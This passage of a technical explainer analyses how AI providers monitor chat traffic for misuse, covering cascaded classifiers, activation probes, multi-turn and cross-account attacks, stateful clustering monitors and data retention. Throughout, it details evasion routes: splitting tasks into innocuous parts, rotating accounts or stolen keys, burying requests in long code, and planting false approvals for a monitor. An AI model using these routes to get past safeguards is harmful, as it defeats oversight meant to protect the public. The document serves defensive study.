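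If the inspector commits to this strategy in advance, the other player obeys the rule while any inspections remain, then breaks it at every opportunity once they run out. An hourly limit on checks could create the same problem. Users usually can't see a background check, but they might notice one that delays or blocks a reply. An attacker who could tell that the limit had been reached could then act unchecked for the rest of the hour. Deciding at random whether to check each turn, with no limit on the number of checks, avoids this problem, but the operator's costs then vary from hour to hour.

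One of von Stengel's examples resembles a decomposition attack. A state steals nuclear material in small amounts, and the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. But an inspector can recognise each theft as a violation, whereas each part of a decomposition attack may look harmless. A chat operator who keeps transcripts can still discover at turn 15 what a user did at turn 3, but von Stengel's inspector can detect a theft only while it is happening.

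## Can a cheap first check decide what gets a full one?

A cheap first check can cut the cost of monitoring by more than 90%. But the full check only reads what the first check flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first check misses.

Engineers call this design a cascade. The operator checks everything with a monitor that uses little compute, then escalates suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive monitor, which makes the final decision.

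### How costs and errors combine

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first monitor on one case, c₂ the cost of running the second, and f the share of cases that the first escalates. The average cost per case is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If the first monitor costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of cases, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second monitor on everything. The first monitor accounts for 77% of that, so escalating fewer cases would save little. Even with no escalations the cost would be 0.33, so the operator needs a cheaper first monitor to save much more.

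If only the second monitor can block, the recall of the cascade is

r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share of attacks that the first monitor escalates and r₂ is the share of those that the second flags. If the first escalates 90% of attacks, even a perfect second monitor can't raise recall above 90%.

False alarms fall in the same way, because the system blocks a harmless case only if both monitors flag it. As Anthropic points out, this lets the operator make the first monitor much more sensitive than one that blocks users directly. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 conversations a day, a first monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. If the second monitor cleared 99% of them, the service would block about 100 users by mistake.

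### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade to reduce the cost of Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads a reply in the context of what led to it. Both stages are exchange classifiers. The first is an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic to the second and accounted for about 77% of the total cost, as the formula predicts.

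The system took 5.4 times less compute to run than the original exchange classifier. Switching to the newer second-stage model, with a more efficient pipeline, cut compute about threefold by itself, so the cascade accounts for only the remaining factor of about two.

Paid testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five let them get detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks that worked across all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

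### Linear probes

A much cheaper first stage is possible because the guarded model has already processed the conversation. As the model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b, and pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

Here ψₜ contains the activations at token t, w contains the weights and b is a constant. The score zₜ can be any number, and pₜ is that score converted to an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

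Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, two for each of 46 × 4,096 activations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the researchers averaged them over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 in the window score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the spike alone doesn't make the passage look harmful. In use, the probe keeps an exponential moving average instead, which gives the most weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

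Training a probe to judge a conversation while it is still going on raises another problem, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm, since half the exchanges that begin this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the penalty at each token according to the averaged score z̄ₜ:

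loss = Σ uₜ × penalty(y, z̄ₜ), with uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and the penalty is the standard one for predicting the wrong probability. Suppose the averaged scores at three points are −3, −2 and 4. The last point gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores add almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can learn to give a harmless beginning a low score. The high score gets nearly the full penalty if the exchange is harmless, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to stop a reply in live use.

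The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks on Anthropic's models. It detected more attacks than the smaller classifier in the two-stage system and nearly as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5. It also wrongly flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

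### Anthropic's production system

The final system combines these parts. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes, and when the score passes a threshold, the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier),

so the probe still influences the decision after escalating. If it gives a mildly suspicious score of 1 and the classifier gives −2, the result is −0.35, which would pass if the threshold for blocking were 0.

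Anthropic ran the system on live traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", a trial that doesn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. The formula for computing power gives the same figure. In the units of the table below, running the second stage of the earlier cascade on all traffic would take 27.8 / 0.43, or about 64. Running it on 5.5% of traffic would take 3.5, and the probe adds almost nothing to that.

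| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

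The evidence that the production system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. Its vulnerability rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. Testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time if the system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were as easy to break as the separate classifiers.

The evidence is firmer when the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally easy to break, a gap that large in favour of the newer ones would appear less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but they aren't, because testers build on their earlier attempts. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions,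 raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with scoring lists. Most of these changes should have helped the testers, so weaker testing probably doesn't explain the lower rates.

Published summaries of this work give different figures. The January 2026 preprint reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier and a refusal rate of 0.05%. The ICLR 2026 conference abstract, also by Cunningham and colleagues, reports a 5.4-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.036% and over 560,000 test queries. Both call their system "production-grade", but the conference figures match the two-stage cascade without probes.

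### What the first stage lets through

A year earlier, in 2025, Anthropic researchers had examined first-stage checks that use little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared ways of detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They used the Claude 3 Sonnet family and trained each detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts.

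A probe with a moving average performed about as well as separate classifiers that used between 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The researchers gave 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the probe, because the real figure depends on confidential details of the model. A classifier made by retraining only the guarded model's last layer used about 4% and performed slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25%.

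As first stages, both methods reduced the whole system's compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than their second stage alone. This can happen when the two stages make different mistakes, because the first stage then removes many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, while missing few attacks.

That advantage may disappear when attackers adapt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weak monitor to rate a prompt as safe with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the strong one. The attacks in their test came partly from people who had been trying to beat other classifiers, so the results don't show how hard it would be to fool the weak monitor.

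Anthropic later argued that probes are hard to fool, since manipulating a model's internal state is much harder than manipulating its output. The 2025 paper raised the opposite concern, that a probe could be less robust under direct attack because it is part of the model being attacked. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo experiments give that concern some support, since their probe tended to rate a harmful reply as less harmful when earlier turns were included. Anthropic's production system had one serious failure in 1,736 hours of live attacks, which is better evidence than stored prompts can provide. But the testers wanted a single strategy that would work across many weapons questions, and a patient attacker with one goal might work differently.

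A cascade can also fail because of bugs in the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that such bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. An operator should therefore test the complete system, including whether flagged cases reach the second monitor.

### Attacks whose turns all look harmless

A cascade can miss attacks spread across turns if its first monitor reads one turn at a time. The second monitor may read the whole conversation, but it runs only if the first flags a single turn as suspicious.

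Suppose the first monitor reads single turns and escalates 10% of harmless ones. If the parts of a decomposition attack look exactly like harmless turns, it escalates 10% of them too. The cascade then does no better than a random 10% sample, which wouldn't need a first monitor. In the earlier seven-part example, a sample of that size had a 34% chance of including a turn late enough to reveal the goal and early enough to stop the attack.

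Real attacks usually leave more traces, and the Oxford benchmark gives an idea of how much the first stage's input matters. With false positives limited to 10%, the benchmark's 2-billion-parameter model would cap a cascade's recall of decomposition attacks at 69% if it read one message and 88% if it read the full history. With a 27-billion-parameter second stage, the cascade would use about 2/27 + 0.10, or 17%, of the compute needed to run the large model on everything. The large model caught 97% of attacks with the full history, so the cascade would lose at least nine percentage points of recall while saving about five-sixths of the compute. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the two stages could well miss some of the same attacks.

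Showing the first monitor more of the conversation needn't cost much. In the example of twenty turns with 600 tokens each, suppose the first monitor's tokens cost a third as much as the second's, and it escalates 10% of turns to the second monitor, which reads the full history. The table gives costs in tokens at the second monitor's price. It assumes that reused text costs the first monitor a tenth of the normal price, that the second monitor can't reuse anything, and that escalations are spread evenly over the conversation.

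| What the first monitor reads | Cost of first monitor | Cost of second monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present turn | 4,000 | 12,600 | 16,600 |
| The full history at every turn | 7,800 | 12,600 | 20,400 |

The wider view raises the total cost by about 23%, excluding text storage. That is probably worth paying for an operator who worries about decomposition attacks.

An operator can also use a running score to decide when to escalate to a full check. A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a full check than when it blocks a user, so the operator can set the threshold lower. In the earlier CUSUM example, attack A reached the blocking threshold of 3 at turn 8, but it would have passed an escalation threshold of 1.5 at turn 5. Attack B never rose above 0.4, so a threshold low enough to escalate it would also escalate a large number of harmless conversations.

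Probes have an advantage in multi-turn conversations because the activations at each token can reflect everything in the model's context. Averaging over nearby tokens doesn't remove this advantage, since each token's activations already depend on the earlier turns. But the wider context helps only if the activations capture the combined meaning of the turns and the probe was trained to recognise it. The training loss that lets a harmless beginning score as harmless works well for an escalation attack, where some later passage is plainly harmful. A pure decomposition attack may have no such passage, in which case a probe trained mostly on openly harmful endings is unlikely to score any token highly.

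### OpenAI's topic filter

In September 2026, OpenAI described a misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra. Its first tier uses fast classifiers to check whether a conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards. If any classifier flags the content, a second model, trained to reason about safety, decides where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

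People can disguise their purpose more easily than their topic. Someone who splits a dangerous chemistry project into innocent questions is still asking about chemistry, so a topic filter may escalate parts that a filter for harmful intent would pass. It would also escalate legitimate chemistry questions. The extra full checks may be acceptable on a general chat service, where most people ask about other things. On a platform for laboratories, the first tier would escalate nearly everything and so avoid few full checks.

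Topic filters also miss parts of a task that fall outside the chosen topics. In the surprise-party example, a filter for food would escalate the cake recipe but not the list of free rooms or the email that leaves out Dana. Since the recipe comes first, the second monitor would read it before the other two parts existed. If the recipe came last, a second monitor that read the full history would have all three parts.

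OpenAI has also expanded the context that its monitors read to catch cyber abuse on accounts it considers higher risk, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from those accounts. A signal that takes little compute can thus determine how much context a second check reads, as well as whether that check happens.

In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. If they detect a pattern associated with harmful content, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check, then either blocks the reply or resumes it. Harmless users notice a delay only when the classifiers flag a reply by mistake. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one, and the cost per token doesn't include that expense.

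### Google's probes for Gemini

The best published measurements of probes on multi-turn attacks come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the input, including earlier turns, but not the reply the model is about to write. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

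Their cascade has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Anthropic's production system sends every high-scoring prompt to its classifier, whereas this design skips the second check for obvious attacks. However, this means the probe can block a user without confirmation.

Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much more certain than the drop in error.

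The multi-turn attacks in the test start with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The comparison conversations cover similar subjects but stay harmless.

| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| The researchers' selected probe | 26.3% | 11.5% |
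| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% |

The two simple linear probes make different mistakes because they combine token scores differently. One averages over the entire input, which dilutes a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens. The other takes the highest moving average, which catches the passage but also picks up every brief spike in an honest discussion of security. The selected probe uses learned weights to average the scores in each ten-token window, then takes the highest average.

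It still missed about a quarter of the attacks, twice as many as Flash, although its training data included multi-turn attacks. Its false-alarm rate was lower, but every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably had only 61 harmless conversations. If so, Flash and the selected probe differed by five false alarms.

In a cascade, the probe would miss somewhat less than 26% of these attacks, because the operator would set the lower threshold below the one used here and let Flash examine the borderline cases. But these attacks all end with an openly malicious request, and attacks whose parts stay harmless to the end would be harder for the probe to catch.

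Long prompts can also get attacks past a first check. The researchers hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of computer code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them, and a more advanced design from earlier work missed 88%. The selected probe missed only 3%, even though its training included no long prompts. When another model disguised attacks by rewriting them as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

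An operator can estimate what its first stage misses by sending the second monitor a small random sample of the cases the first stage didn't escalate. In a cascade like Anthropic's, where a probe that uses almost no compute escalates 5.5% of traffic, sampling 1% of the rest would raise total compute from 5.5% to about 6.4% of what running the second monitor on everything would use. The estimate would take time to build up. If a service has 100 harmful conversations a day and the first stage misses 26 of them, a 1% sample would include about eight of the missed conversations in a month.

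## What if the parts are spread over separate conversations or accounts?

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the operation. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

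The group's software divided each intrusion into technical jobs, handed them to separate instances of Claude and collected the results from multiple sessions. Anthropic describes the jobs as "small, seemingly innocent tasks", and no instance received the full context. The hackers also claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

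A check that reads one conversation at a time can't connect the parts of an attack spread over several, even if it reads every conversation in full. If the three requests in the surprise-party attack come from three accounts, each conversation has a single turn, so a whole-context check reads the same text as a per-turn check.

The monitor therefore has to see several conversations together, and the operator has to decide which ones. Reading every combination is impossible because a service with 100,000 conversations a day has about 167 trillion possible sets of three. The operator can narrow the choice by grouping conversations from the same account, looking for signs that accounts belong together, or grouping requests with similar content.

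### A memory for each account

Grouping by account is the simplest option. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that models with strong safety training refused and that weaker, unguarded models usually got wrong, so an attacker would have a reason to seek help from a strong model.

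They compared several attacks, each with up to twelve requests per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best single-turn jailbreak | Split into separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

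Splitting had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question but answered 48% of the parts. Jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions anyway. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so the figures overstate how much the attacker learned.

The parts were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Reading one request at a time, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Ordinary traffic would be easier to tell apart from an attack than the harmless requests in this test, which were made by splitting up questions that leading models answer from an existing benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

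Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory of each account's requests across all its conversations. Their first version kept up to about a hundred of the most recent requests. It worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones. If an attack has seven parts spread evenly over 400 requests, a window of 100 contains fewer than two of them on average.

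The second version kept the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old they were, and a language model read them together to judge the account. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for accounts. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the memory helped much more when the model reading it was good at connecting the requests.

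Harmless requests could still hide an attack from this version. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmless request outscores a harmful one 24% of the time. On average, about 94 of 393 harmless requests would score higher than a harmful part, so a memory with 30 places would leave out many harmful parts. A larger memory would keep more of them, but it would also give the judge more harmless text to read.

### When an account isn't a person

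Keeping a separate memory for each account can miss an attack spread over several. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can rotate between accounts, but argue that this costs money and may leave traces. They cite the espionage campaign as evidence that banning accounts can work against a sophisticated group, though Anthropic didn't say how the group had divided its activity between accounts.

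A well-funded attacker can easily afford new accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic's terms forbid doing this to copy Claude. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

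A single request in these campaigns could look like ordinary data analysis, but the pattern became clear when variations of the request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through signals such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, so it didn't have to rely on the content of the requests alone.

Anthropic's bans on individual accounts had limited effect. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans those who don't.

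Stolen access keys cause the opposite problem, because one account then has two users. For a month in 2026, a hacktivist ran a campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, rotating between the keys so that the requests blended in with their owners' requests. A memory for each account would mix the owner's requests with the attacker's, and banning the account would cut off its owner.

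The sheer volume of a distillation campaign allows a purely statistical check. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a window of recent requests with past requests known to be harmless, using a standard measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If k(x, y) is the similarity of two requests, the measure is

MMD² = average k within the window + average k within the past traffic − 2 × average k between the two.

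The detector's score is near zero when recent requests are as similar to past requests as the requests within each group are to one another. If the average similarity is 0.5 within one group, 0.4 within the other, and 0.35 between them, the score is 0.5 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.2. The detector worked on fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, including windows that mixed requests from many users.

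This method suits attacks that make up a large share of the traffic. The measure scales with the square of the attack's share, so an attack that supplies half the requests in a window gives a quarter of the full signal, while seven requests in a window of a thousand give about one twenty-thousandth. An alarm also applies to the whole window, so the operator still has to find the accounts responsible.

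### Grouping requests by what they are about

A smaller attack leaves too little traffic for such a test, but its requests may still resemble each other. In May 2026, a research team described an "online stateful monitor" that looks for related requests across all accounts as the requests arrive. To test it, the team built an attack that splits a hard cybersecurity task among several accounts. A standard monitor, which reads each conversation separately, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier attacks by agents.

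The stateful monitor handles a request as follows:

1. A first check scores how suspicious the request is.
2. A second model converts the request to an embedding.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of requests with similar meanings from any account, and assigns the request to the clusters it matches.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious excerpts, without duplicates, and a record of which session each one came from.
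5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads the excerpts together and decides whether to allow the request.

The language model's instructions tell it to give suspicious steps more weight when they recur across sessions than when they repeat within one. It can also deny a request if a single conversation was already suspicious and contains a concrete attack step.

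The average cost per request is

s + e + M × d + q × J,

where s is the cost of the first check and e the cost of the embedding. M is the number of clusters, d the cost of one comparison, q the share of requests that reach the language model and J the cost of its review.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes less computation than comparing it with all past requests because there are far fewer centres. Suppose the monitor has grouped a million past requests into 1,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every centre takes about a million multiplications, while comparing it with every past request takes a billion. Adding the request to an existing cluster requires only 1,000 comparisons, while regrouping everything would require comparing the centres with each other, which takes about 500,000.

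The language model's reviews can be long and still use few tokens on average. If a review covers 10,000 tokens of excerpts and 1% of requests need one, the average is 100 tokens per request, a sixth of a typical turn in the earlier example. In the team's tests, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

### How much the shared memory helped

The team tested the monitor on simulated data-centre traffic with different proportions of harmless conversations. They measured recall as the share of campaigns caught, where one campaign can include many conversations, and the false positive rate as the share of harmless conversations flagged.

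| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.5% |

At the higher ratio, the stateful monitor could catch more attacks if the operator accepted more false alarms. It reached 85% recall while flagging 4.3% of harmless conversations, whereas the standard monitor had to flag 9.0% to catch as many. At that setting, the stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. Its detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall. Earlier detection can matter a great deal in a cyberattack, where the later steps usually do the most harm, but 25 harmful steps is still a long delay.

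The benefit is moderate, and detection would be harder in real traffic. The service in the earlier example has 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, about ten times the highest ratio in the table. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it would flag about 1,500 harmless conversations a day. The team reports that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this narrowing. The gap in recall is roughly ten points at both ratios, although both monitors catch fewer campaigns at the higher ratio.

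Simulated traffic may also make clustering look easier or harder than it would be on a live service. Real customers often send nearly identical requests because they use the same software, which would create large harmless clusters for an attacker to hide in. But a live operator has information that the simulation may lack, such as payment details and account age.

A more basic limit of clustering is that the parts of an attack have to resemble each other. Several requests in a cyberattack may concern the same target or program, so they tend to land in the same cluster. The parts of the surprise party have little in common. The cake recipe would be grouped with other recipes and the email with other office messages, so the language model would never read them together. Grouping by account would catch this attack if one person sent all three requests from the same account, so each method can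 catch attacks that the other misses. Neither catches it if the requests come from three accounts with nothing else to link them.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the stateful monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could clear its memory and start again. Real attackers would rarely have such access, so this test was much harder than the tests with stored attacks that produced many of the results for other monitors.

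The testers found two main weaknesses. First, changes in wording could scatter the parts of an attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The team then had the monitor match each request to a set of related clusters instead of just the nearest one. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious excerpts.

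During the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as distributed attacks, because testers refining a jailbreak tried variations of it in different sessions, even after changing user names. The chance of a flag rose as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation it rose early and then levelled off.

Some testers tried to mislead the language model by planting false approvals in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. The monitor changed during the exercise, so these rates don't measure the final version precisely. The team says an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

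### Innocent users who look connected

Monitoring across accounts creates a new kind of false alarm, in which a user is suspected because of what other people do. Suppose thirty students on a security course each work on a different part of the same exercise from their own accounts. Their requests are related, technical and spread over many sessions, like those of a distributed attack. The stateful monitor's language model is instructed not to deny requests just because they mention security exercises or software flaws. Its instructions also include a warning that the policy is deliberately cautious and may block legitimate defensive work.

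Many people have separate accounts for work and private use, and relatives or colleagues often share a payment card or an internet connection. Even a very accurate method of linking accounts makes many mistakes if it compares every pair. A service with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs, so a method that wrongly links one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links. Links between accounts can help in deciding which conversations to read together, but a link alone is poor grounds for a ban.

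Some accounts also represent thousands of people, because a company has built a product on the model and sends all its customers' requests through one account. Suppose 1% of harmless requests look somewhat suspicious. An individual who sends 400 requests would have about four of these in a 30-place memory. A company that sends 40,000 would have about 400, enough to fill its memory with suspicious-looking requests from unrelated customers. The operator can avoid this only if the company passes on an identifier for each user.

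These mistakes do the most harm if the operator bans accounts automatically, because someone could lose an account for asking an ordinary question that happened to resemble a stranger's attack.

### Keeping enough data to connect the parts

A monitor can't connect today's request with last week's unless someone has stored last week's. Many businesses don't want their AI provider to keep any of their data, and some pay for "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually, although some serious risks may become visible only across several.

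Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default stored prompts and replies for at least 30 days for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5. Its stated reason, in *Covered Models*, is that "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". Automated systems review the stored data by default.

Business customers objected, and Anthropic softened the rule in September. In November, the 30-day rule was still the default, but eligible customers could temporarily choose zero retention for their own internal applications. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change. Anthropic plans to move these customers to a system that combines automated monitoring with storage in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until then, its real-time classifiers still check their traffic, but a classifier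 that checks each exchange as it happens has no stored history to compare it with.

OpenAI is testing a similar compromise, "Private Safety Processing", with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes a second version, still in development, in which OpenAI would store the content but the customer would control the encryption keys. In both versions, automated systems look for misuse across interactions and send OpenAI limited safety signals without revealing the prompts or replies.

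These arrangements keep the provider's employees from reading customers' data, but software still has to read it to find a pattern. Storing only scores and embeddings would reduce what a leak could expose, though an embedding still carries much of a request's meaning. Storing less would also weaken the monitor, because the language model in the stateful design decides by reading excerpts of the original text, which would no longer be available.

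A time limit on storage also limits which parts a monitor can connect. If an attacker sends one of seven parts each week, a 30-day store never contains more than five of them. Longer storage would close this gap but reduce privacy for everyone, including the vast majority of users who have done nothing wrong.

If each customer's data is kept in a separate store, a monitor inside one store can connect that customer's conversations with each other but not with another customer's. If an attacker uses stolen keys from several companies, each store contains only part of the attack. The provider could then connect the parts only if the safety signals it receives are detailed enough to match, and more detailed signals would reveal more about what customers are doing.
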